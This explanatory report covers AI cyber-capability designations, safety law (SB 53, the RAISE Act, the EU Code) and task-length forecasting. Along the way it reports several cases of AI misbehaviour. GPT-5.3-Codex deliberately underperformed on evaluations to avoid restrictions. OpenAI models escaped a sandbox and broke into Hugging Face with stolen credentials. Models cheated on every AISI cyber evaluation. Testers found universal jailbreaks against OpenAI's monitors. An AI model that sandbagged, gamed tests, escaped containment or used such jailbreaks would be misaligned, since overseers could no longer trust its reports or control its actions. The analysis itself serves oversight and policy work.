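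Under this standard, a dangerous model that failed one of the cyber tests, deliberately or not, would not be designated High. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology. In some cases its reasoning referred to avoiding restrictions on its release. Apollo did not report this behaviour on the cyber tests.

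The main objection is that a designation under this standard tells outsiders little about what the model can do. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is truly High. A High model would pass all the tests 95% of the time, and a model that isn't High would pass them 40% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a failure reduces the chance that the model is High to about 2%, but a pass raises it only to

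(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 37%

At 37%, the designated model is probably not High, but precautions are still worth taking if the loss they would prevent is at least about 1.7 times the loss from a false alarm. The tests become less informative as models improve. If models that aren't High start passing 90% of the time, a pass raises the probability that a model is High only from 20% to 21%.

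Anthropic had this problem in biology. When it announced its revised safety policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that its models now passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but it found that its own uncertainty made for "a weak external case".

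People easily overlook this uncertainty when they talk about a designation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", as Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*. The system card makes a weaker claim. Forecasting the date of a designation under this standard means forecasting when a model will pass a company's tests, which may be well before it has the capability.

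None of this makes the standard a bad trigger for safeguards. A company could make each designation more informative by publishing its estimate of the probability that the model has the capability.

OpenAI did not apply the same caution to the risk that the model might act against the company itself. Its framework had called for safeguards before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability. In February, OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously over long periods. It acknowledged it had no robust test of this ability and relied on indirect ones. Mowshowitz argued that the original wording was clear and that OpenAI should have assumed high autonomy if it could not rule it out. The dispute led to a complaint under California law.

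OpenAI monitored internal use of the model and took the results as a sign that the model had a low propensity for misalignment. But the company conceded that the monitoring was not an adequate safeguard, because it did not run in real time and so could not prevent harm.

### The first safeguards

OpenAI's safeguards had to separate attackers from defenders even when both make the same request. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". OpenAI therefore trained the model to help fully with low-risk cyber work, withhold the most dangerous details in high-risk work such as complex exploitation, and refuse harmful actions such as stealing credentials.

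Two monitors checked the conversations. A fast one looked for material related to cybersecurity, and OpenAI set it to catch at least 90% of such material. A slower one, which could reason about the content, then assigned it to a group. On deliberately difficult examples, the slower monitor caught 77.8% of the dangerous prompts and 88.8% of the dangerous answers. Only 24.1% of the answers it flagged were dangerous, so reviewers would have many false alarms to work through.

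When the monitors found suspicious activity, OpenAI could send the requests to GPT-5.2, which it considered less capable at cyber work. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for developers, warned that rerouting might also affect people doing legitimate work. Test results conflict on how much rerouting reduced the danger. GPT-5.2-thinking solved far fewer of OpenAI's range scenarios than GPT-5.3-Codex, but did at least as well in all three of Irregular's categories.

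OpenAI intended trusted access to limit the burden on defenders. Logged-in users could use the model's advanced cyber abilities by default, but those who often did so for high-risk work had to verify their identity to keep access. Companies could apply on behalf of whole teams, and security researchers could ask to join an invitation-only programme with fewer restrictions. OpenAI also promised $10 million in credits for defensive work and free scanning for some open-source projects. It delayed full access through its API, the interface that lets other programs use the model automatically and at scale.

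Outside testers could get past some of these safeguards. In 1,375 hours of testing the slower monitor, they found six universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that defeat a safeguard across many different requests. A separate campaign found 132 cases in which the monitor failed to block something it should have. The UK's AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. That jailbreak worked on 77.8% of a set of forbidden cyber requests, with up to 200 attempts allowed per request.

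OpenAI still judged that it had sufficiently minimised the risk. It argued that new universal jailbreaks would be hard to find, that its monitoring could still catch people who used them, and that it could quickly fix any that became public. The Institute found one in ten hours, which is evidence against the first claim, at least for skilled attackers. The rest of the argument depends on OpenAI noticing misuse among many false alarms. OpenAI also acknowledged that attackers might split an operation into small requests that each look harmless.

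A month later, OpenAI extended this approach from its specialised coding model to ChatGPT. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.4 Thinking as OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability.

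## Laws that ask developers to look ahead, July 2025 to 2026

A California law in force since January 2026 required large developers to publish safety frameworks and comply with them, so OpenAI was legally bound by its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex that February.

Lawmakers had to decide which developers to cover before anyone could test their next models. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act base coverage mainly on training compute. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, which gives its developer extra safety duties. The state laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

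Compute has an advantage over test scores because a company knows roughly how much a training run will use before it begins, when the new model has no scores yet. SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), even covers a developer that has only started training if it intends to pass its compute limit. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law applies, and whether outsiders can check.

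### Why compute is a crude forecast

A compute limit is in effect a forecast that models above it may be dangerous and models below it probably aren't. Gains in efficiency make this forecast less accurate. Suppose better algorithms and data halve the compute needed for a given ability each year. A model that takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁶ in two years, and after that a developer could train it without coming under either state law. Companies also tend to train with more compute over time, so a fixed limit begins to cover models well behind the best ones.

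In July 2025 the EU limit still covered every frontier model, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). The code explains how to comply with the AI Act. But its drafters had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have the extra duties, and they warned in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that the limit might soon no longer fit the models it was meant for.

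Developers can also add ability after the initial training. Both state laws count the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, but a small amount can have a large effect. Suppose a company uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for initial training and 5 × 10²⁴ to teach the model to program by trial and error. The total is just below the state limit, even if the last 5% turned a text predictor into a capable agent. Neither law counts the compute a model uses while working on a task, although much of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's jump in cyber scores came from working for longer.

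The European Commission can correct some of these errors by designating a model below the limit as a systemic risk if its capabilities are equivalent, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. California's lawmakers removed a similar power from SB 53 before passing it. An analysis by the California Assembly lists this removal and the exclusion of all models below the compute limit among several concessions to the bill's opponents. The legislature now has to update the definitions itself. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group ARI says it thinks California can keep them up to date because it passes hundreds of bills a year. ARI argues that Congress could take years, so a federal version would need an agency with the power to change the definitions.

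California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broader bill in 2024 partly because it singled out models by size and cost. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53 also selects models by size, but it mostly requires their developers to disclose what they are doing.

### The EU duty to estimate when a model will cross the next tier

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, but gives little detail on how. The Commission published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* for this purpose on 10 July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the code is voluntary. The safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), is a set of commitments by the companies that sign.

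Each signatory writes a framework, much as OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already done. The framework defines tiers for each risk based on what a model can do. The Code names cyber offence as one of the risks, so every signatory has to assess it and define tiers for it. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached, so a company whose model reaches the top tier has to add another.

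The company defines the tiers. METR published a template with a sample cyber tier for a model that can carry out attacks of a certain sophistication by itself, but noted that the Code doesn't prescribe this language.

The framework must also contain "estimates of timelines when Signatories reasonably foresee that they will have a model" above the highest tier that any of their existing models has reached. A signatory may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may use surveys or forecasts made with other companies. It must justify the estimate and explain its assumptions and uncertainties. After a release, it must make its best efforts to gather information relevant to the estimate.

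Suppose a signatory's best model is in the second of its cyber tiers. The signatory might estimate a 50% chance that a model will reach the third tier within six months and a 90% chance within eighteen. This forecast would be much more useful than OpenAI's warning in November 2025 that models would cross the High threshold "in the near future". The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these companies, could check the forecast against what happened, because signatories must give the office unredacted access to their frameworks. But a company crosses few tiers, so it could take years to learn whether its 50% forecasts come true half the time.

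The Code's wording also seems to allow very vague estimates. A company could probably comply with an interval almost eight years wide, like the one in the 2025 forecast for RE-Bench, as long as it justified the estimate.

Other parts of the Code require signatories to look ahead over shorter periods. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must describe how it plans to develop the model over the next six months and how later versions may differ in ability. It must also review its framework at least once a year, considering how it expects to develop and use its models over the next twelve months. When it judges whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin that accounts for later improvements, weak elicitation and the accuracy of similar past assessments. A developer whose earlier assessments proved too optimistic should therefore use a wider margin.

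If a signatory to the Code can reasonably foresee that a risk will "soon" be unacceptable, it has to act before it continues to develop, sell or use the model, for example by adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model. The Code doesn't define "soon" in months here.

The Commission held back from enforcement until 2 August 2026, according to the compliance website GPAI Safeguards. It can enforce the Act but not the Code. A company that relies on the Code to comply with the Act has committed to the timeline estimates. A company that hasn't signed must still assess and reduce systemic risk, but it can try to show in another way that it does so, possibly without forecasting. Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

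### What California and New York require

Both state laws require a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and tests whether a model has reached them. Neither law requires an estimate of when a model will cross a threshold. The developer may change its framework but must publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results with each new frontier model, and regularly send the state a confidential summary of risks from models it uses internally.

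The table compares SB 53 with the final RAISE Act, as printed in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| What the framework describes | How the developer "approaches" thresholds | "In detail", how the developer "handles" thresholds |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining, or having good reason to believe, that it occurred |
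| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two laws' framework requirements as identical. One small difference, the words "in detail," could matter if a developer publishes a vague threshold. New York also created an oversight office that can add reporting and publication requirements without a new law. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office and help pay for its work.

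Both laws define catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Expert-level help with a biological weapon is enough to qualify, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. The definition would apparently not cover a model that made human hackers ten times as productive, however much damage the hackers did.

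Lawmakers narrowed SB 53. Earlier versions required independent audits from 2030 and set a maximum penalty of $10 million. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, lawmakers also added an exemption for misleading statements that a company makes reasonably and in good faith. New York also cut its penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

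### Attempts to override the state laws

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it. In August 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, Congress was still deadlocked and the administration was still trying to stop states from acting alone.

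The states went ahead with their laws anyway. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The state's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The office opened registration for developers on 10 November, and a week later New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). A similar law in Illinois takes effect in 2027 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026).

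Some supporters of national rules see the state laws as useful experiments. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* argues that Congress should learn from them instead of treating them as an obstacle. OpenAI calls its version "reverse federalism", in which states would adopt compatible rules while Congress debates, and those rules would eventually become the national standard.

### The Hugging Face break-in was not reportable

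The first large incident after SB 53 took effect fell outside its reporting rules. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, using stolen credentials and carrying out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident, although California law didn't require it to (KQED, *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*).

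SB 53 mostly requires reports of incidents that have killed or injured someone or caused catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and this materially increases catastrophic risk. Lawmakers had narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause harm, so a company can leave a near miss unreported, even though near misses are some of the best evidence for predicting a later disaster.

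In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. The change would require developers to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI had not supported SB 53 until after Newsom signed it. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode found the company's account of its past support "a little funny" but welcomed the request, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to many policymakers. The legislative session was almost over when OpenAI made the request, and in November the state was still only recommending broader incident reporting.

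### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyber capability after the model passed all three of the company's tests. At that level, the framework called for safeguards against misalignment, to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

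OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. It called the relevant wording ambiguous and read it as requiring the extra safeguards only for a model that could also work autonomously for long periods. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests, and that its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

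The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced OpenAI model had already ranked first in benchmarks of autonomous work. The group also argued that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release. Calvin, who had also read the documents, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

SB 53 treats making a misleading statement about a framework and failing to follow the framework as separate violations, and its good-faith exemption covers only statements. If OpenAI honestly and reasonably believed its reading of its framework, the exemption could protect it from a charge of misleading the public, but not from a charge of breaking the framework. A court would have to decide what the framework required. OpenAI's strongest argument would be that it meant the safeguards for autonomous models, because a model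 that can't work alone for long has less opportunity to undermine its developer. Its weakest point is that it explained this only in the system card for the model in question.

Only California's attorney general can bring such a case, so no court will rule on which reading is correct unless the attorney general sues. In February, the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

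### An incentive to write vague thresholds

Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own safety plan and change it when necessary, but it must follow the plan and be honest about it, so it has a reason to promise less.

Under California's law, a specific promise carries more legal risk than a vague one, even though it is more useful. Suppose one developer promises extra safeguards for any model that completes 80% of the attacks in a particular cyber range, and another promises them for any model that "significantly" helps attackers. Both have described how they approach thresholds, so both have arguably met California's requirement. If the first developer's model scores 85%, the attorney general can use a published result to show that the developer owed the safeguards.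 To show the same for the second developer, the state would need experts to argue about whether its model helps attackers "significantly".

The law could also discourage companies from assigning models a higher capability level as a precaution. The complaint depended on OpenAI's choice to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High without proof that it had reached that level. After seeing the case, another company with uncertain results might treat its model as below High. The EU's duty to estimate timelines has a similar weakness, because a company may have to act immediately if it forecasts a dangerous model soon but can wait if it forecasts one later.

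The size of the penalty limits these incentives. For the smallest company that SB 53 treats as a large developer, the maximum penalty for one violation, $1 million, is about 0.2% of annual revenue. If a model would bring in a tenth of that revenue, delaying it by a month would cost the company about $4 million, which is more than the penalty. Such a company therefore has little financial reason either to reword its thresholds or to obey them. Bad publicity and the chance of several violations may matter more.

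According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development if their models approached certain limits. This is consistent with legal risk discouraging firm promises, but competition between the companies could also explain it.

New York can resist vague wording by insisting on detail, and the EU Code requires measurable tiers. In California, how detailed frameworks should be is one of the decisions still to be made in implementing SB 53, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Singer, Bateman and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment and other institutions. The paper defends the law as a first step that lets companies use their expertise while giving the state evidence for later rules. That defence depends on the evidence being specific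 enough to check.

In September 2026 California moved towards outside checks on AI when Newsom signed two bills. SB 813 sets criteria for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by 2029. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected to separate Californian standards. Later that month Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*.

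In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the resulting proposals, which are recommendations and not law. The state would set minimum standards instead of leaving them to companies. Developers would need independent testing throughout training and use, and the state could order an emergency shutdown or limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Companies would gain much less from vague wording, but the state would have to define dangerous abilities before anyone had measured them.

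## Extrapolating the length of cyber tasks AI can complete, November 2025 to May 2026

The EU's code asks companies to estimate when their models will reach the next level of danger. One way to do this is to extend the trend in time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) introduced the method and found that the time horizon for software tasks had doubled about every seven months for six years. If that continued, within five years AI agents would be able to do a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks.

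The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and a small Australian group, Lyptus Research, then applied the method to cyber tasks.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a task and times them. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. METR then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

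log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes people t minutes. A better model has a higher α, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which p is one half. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed it as the main measure. The 80% horizon is shorter by 1.39/β doublings. If β is 0.7, that is about two doublings, so a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of about one hour. If β stays the same from one model to the next, both horizons grow at the same rate, and METR finds similar trends for the two.

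A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which models usually finish much faster. A model with that horizon succeeds at about half of such tasks on average, but its chances vary widely from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A forecast that models will reach a 20-hour horizon is therefore a poor guide to whether they will manage a particular 20-hour attack.

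### From eight months to 4.7

In AISI's tasks, a model must find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the length of task the best models completed half the time rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling roughly every eight months, and called the figure an upper bound.

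In February 2026, AISI made a new estimate using models released since late 2024, when reasoning models such as o1 appeared. The length of cyber tasks these models could complete with an 80% success rate and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task had doubled every 4.7 months. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both this trend and the earlier one.

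If the doubling time d stays constant, the horizon after t months is

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

where h₀ is the horizon today. Reaching a longer horizon H takes d × log₂(H/h₀) months. A 40-hour task, a working week for an expert, is 5.3 doublings away from a one-hour horizon. That takes 43 months at the November rate and 25 months at the February one. For a forecaster counting from the start of 2026, the revision moved the date from the summer of 2029 to early 2028.

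AISI warns that its fitted curve is "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". But AISI tracks the rate to help governments prepare, and anyone who uses the rate to decide how soon to act is treating it as a forecast.

### The Lyptus study

Sean Peters, who later founded Lyptus, had tried the method on cyber tasks before AISI published its estimate. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) found a doubling time of about five months across five benchmarks, fairly close to AISI's later figure. But it found that the best models had a 50% chance of completing six-minute tasks, while AISI put their horizon at over an hour at about the same time. This tenfold difference is 3.3 doublings, or almost a year and a half of progress at Peters's rate. Weak elicitation may explain part of the gap, since *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) lists single-shot testing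 among the first study's limitations.

The larger Lyptus study used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the 50% horizon grew from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex in 2026. This is about 8.5 doublings in seven years, or one every 9.8 months. From 2024 onwards, the horizon doubled every 5.7 months.

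Lyptus also found that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about 5.7 months, which is how long task length takes to double at the recent rate. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* later put the gap at four to seven months. If the lag stays the same, a forecaster can add it to the date for the best closed model to estimate when anyone will be able to download a model with the same ability.

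### How much the starting date matters

The table shows how long it would take to get from a one-hour horizon to a 40-hour one at each published rate. METR's figures are for software in general.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Months from 1 hour to 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 52 |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 43 |
| METR, since 2019 | 7 months | 37 |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 30 |
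| AISI, since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 25 |
| METR, since 2024, older tasks | 109 days | 19 |
| METR, since 2024, newer tasks | 89 days | 16 |

Lyptus's two rates come from the same study and differ by 22 months. A trend that starts in 2019 includes several years of slower progress, but one that starts in 2024 is based on few models. METR's last two rows differ only because METR changed its set of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) says the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

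Choosing a starting date means deciding whether the recent speed will last. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, took up a sizeable share of spending on compute. Companies could then no longer increase spending on reinforcement learning so quickly. In cyber, growth instead sped up with the two models of April 2026.

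### How much the token budget matters

AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens keeps results comparable over time but understates what newer models can do. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and Irregular, found that recent models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators normally allowed. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after using more than 10 million tokens. An attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which a criminal group could easily afford.

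The token limit affects long tasks most, because they need more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in the summer of 2026, estimates that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week of work, though individual tasks vary a lot. No model finished The Last Ones, a cyber range that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. A model that fails a long task under a low limit may simply have run out of tokens.

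AISI then recalculated its horizons with 50 million tokens per task. The 80% horizon of the best models rose from about 2 hours to about 14. The trend over the previous year also became about 60% steeper, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones.

These two effects compound. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it takes 20 months to grow from two hours to 40, but only seven months to grow from 14 hours to 40. If the trend is also 60% steeper, the doubling time falls to 2.9 months (4.7 divided by 1.6), and growing from 14 hours to 40 takes about four months. This calculation is rough because AISI's 4.7-month and 60% figures come from different sets of models. The 14-hour figure is also uncertain, because the longest task in AISI's suite in May was only 12 hours. But Lyptus saw a similar effect when it gave GPT-5.3-Codex 10 million tokens instead of 2 million, and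 the model's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5.

A fixed low limit is reasonable for comparing models from different years, but estimates of when attackers will be able to do something should use a budget that attackers could afford.

METR (2026) describes measures that account for spending directly. One is the expenditure horizon, the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a person who spends the same amount. It has no finite value once agents beat people at every budget.

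### Too few long tasks

AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more. Even with the 2.5-million-token limit, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. If a model passes every long task, AISI cannot see where its success rate starts to fall, so the upper end of the estimate is almost a guess. Without the limit, AISI could not calculate horizons for these models at all.

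METR had the same problem, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that even its enlarged task set was nearly saturated. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Small choices in the analysis matter more as models approach this limit. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, though this would move a forecast by less than two months at AISI's rate.

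More money alone would not fix this. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* quotes a reply from a defender of the method, who explained that long tasks are hard to design and that models had partly saturated one new set while METR and Epoch AI were still building it.

By March 2026, a METR researcher no longer thought it plausible that AI agents would still fail half of 24-hour software tasks at the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the researcher instead guessed that the task length at which agents succeed half the time would be over 100 hours by then, though METR might not have tasks long enough to check this.

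*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends METR's trend to tasks of up to 2,000 hours, a working year. Following METR's rule, it excludes models with horizons above 16 hours because those measurements are unreliable, but these models are the most likely to show whether progress has sped up. The paper describes its dates as an extrapolation, not a forecast of when AI will replace products.

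### Uncertain human times

AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Even measured times can be too short or too long. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that METR counts only successful attempts, which makes tasks look shorter because slower people are more likely to give up. METR thinks its times are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about each task than people who do such work every day.

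If every task-time estimate is wrong by the same factor, the doubling time doesn't change, and a twofold error makes the forecast early or late by only one doubling time. Errors that grow with task length are worse because they change the doubling time itself. Suppose that tasks labelled one hour do take an hour, but tasks labelled eight hours take only four. Progress from the first group to the second would look like three doublings but be only two, so a measured doubling time of 4.7 months would really be about seven.

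Length may also be an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. They let difficulty follow a flexible curve instead of assuming that it rises by the same amount with every doubling of length. Among tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

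Their version predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's method did. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they see no reason why this should continue for tasks longer than those in the data. A forecast of 40-hour attacks depends on that part of the curve. Models could reach 40 hours sooner than the trend implies if difficulty levels off there, or much later if it rises steeply.

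### Tasks without defenders

AISI's time-horizon tasks cover only some of the skills a real attack requires, and even its more complex ranges have no active defenders. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluations now need people who can detect and counter the attack, because simpler tests have become too easy for models. Tests with human defenders cost more, and their results depend on the defenders' skill.

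Network defenses could delay when a 40-hour horizon becomes dangerous, because an attacker discovered in the third hour can't use the remaining 37. The time-horizon trend can't show how long that delay would be, and many real networks are poorly defended.

Models can also earn points without the ability the task is meant to test. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Evaluators can rescore such attempts, as METR does after reviewing suspicious ones, but any they miss make the horizon look longer. In cyber tasks, it is not always clear whether cheating should count as an error, because hacking includes finding unintended ways into a system.

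### A jump or a new trend

AISI checked its 4.7-month estimate by leaving out one model at a time. The result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which would put the 40-hour task 22 to 27 months away. The estimate was also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's software results for the same period. It described past models well, but the next two, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded it. Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks also put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend and GPT-5.5 two or three months ahead, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*.

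A model far above the trend line could be either a single jump, after which progress returns to the old rate, or the start of faster growth. Suppose the trend line is at one hour when a model arrives with a four-hour horizon. The 40-hour task is then about 16 months away if the horizon goes back to doubling every 4.7 months, or about ten months away if it now doubles every three.

Early results can't easily separate these cases. After three months, the horizon would be 6.2 hours at the old rate and eight hours at the faster one, a difference well within the measurement error. After a year it would be 23 or 64 hours, but both are beyond the longest tasks. In May AISI said that it was unclear which case applied. Its July recalculation made the past year's trend steeper but did not settle the question, and by late November AISI had not announced a new doubling time.

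### What happens if compute slows down

All these extrapolations assume that whatever has driven progress will continue at the same pace. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled what would happen if the growth of compute slowed. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute and on how efficiently algorithms use it. Better algorithms come from experiments, which need compute too. From this and the steady growth of both compute and horizons since 2019, they derive

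future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

Halving the growth rate of compute therefore doubles the time it takes for task length to double. Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute keeps growing at a similar rate until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. Under those projections, models would reach a 50% success rate on one-month software tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay would be seven years for an 80% success rate.

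The delay is larger for longer tasks because more of the progress has to happen after the slowdown. The table applies this to an invented cyber example in which the time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every 4.7 months for two years, then every 9.4 months.

| Task length | Months without a slowdown | Months with a slowdown | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (a working week) | 25 | 26 | 1 |
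| 167 hours (a working month) | 35 | 45 | 11 |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 52 | 79 | 28 |

A slowdown in 2028 would therefore hardly affect preparations for week-long attacks. The token budget and the starting date matter much more for those.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of their model on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but share the same algorithms. The horizon rose fairly steadily, by a factor of about 2.8 for every tenfold increase in compute, but levelled off somewhat for the largest models. If the levelling off is real, the delays would be longer, with one-week tasks arriving seven years late instead of two. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider two families decisive evidence.

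The model assumes that compute, not the supply of researchers, limits how fast algorithms improve. This assumption excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems doing AI research speed up progress without more compute. Such a singularity could eliminate the predicted delays. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, as halving compute growth would still cut horizon growth by about 45%.

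The jump in cyber ability in 2026 doesn't refute the predicted delays, because the forecasts were for software and the slowdown was expected to start only around 2028. The jump is harder to square with the assumption that horizons grow in step with compute. Unless compute also began to grow faster after 2024, something outside the model, such as the new emphasis on reinforcement learning, must have sped up progress.

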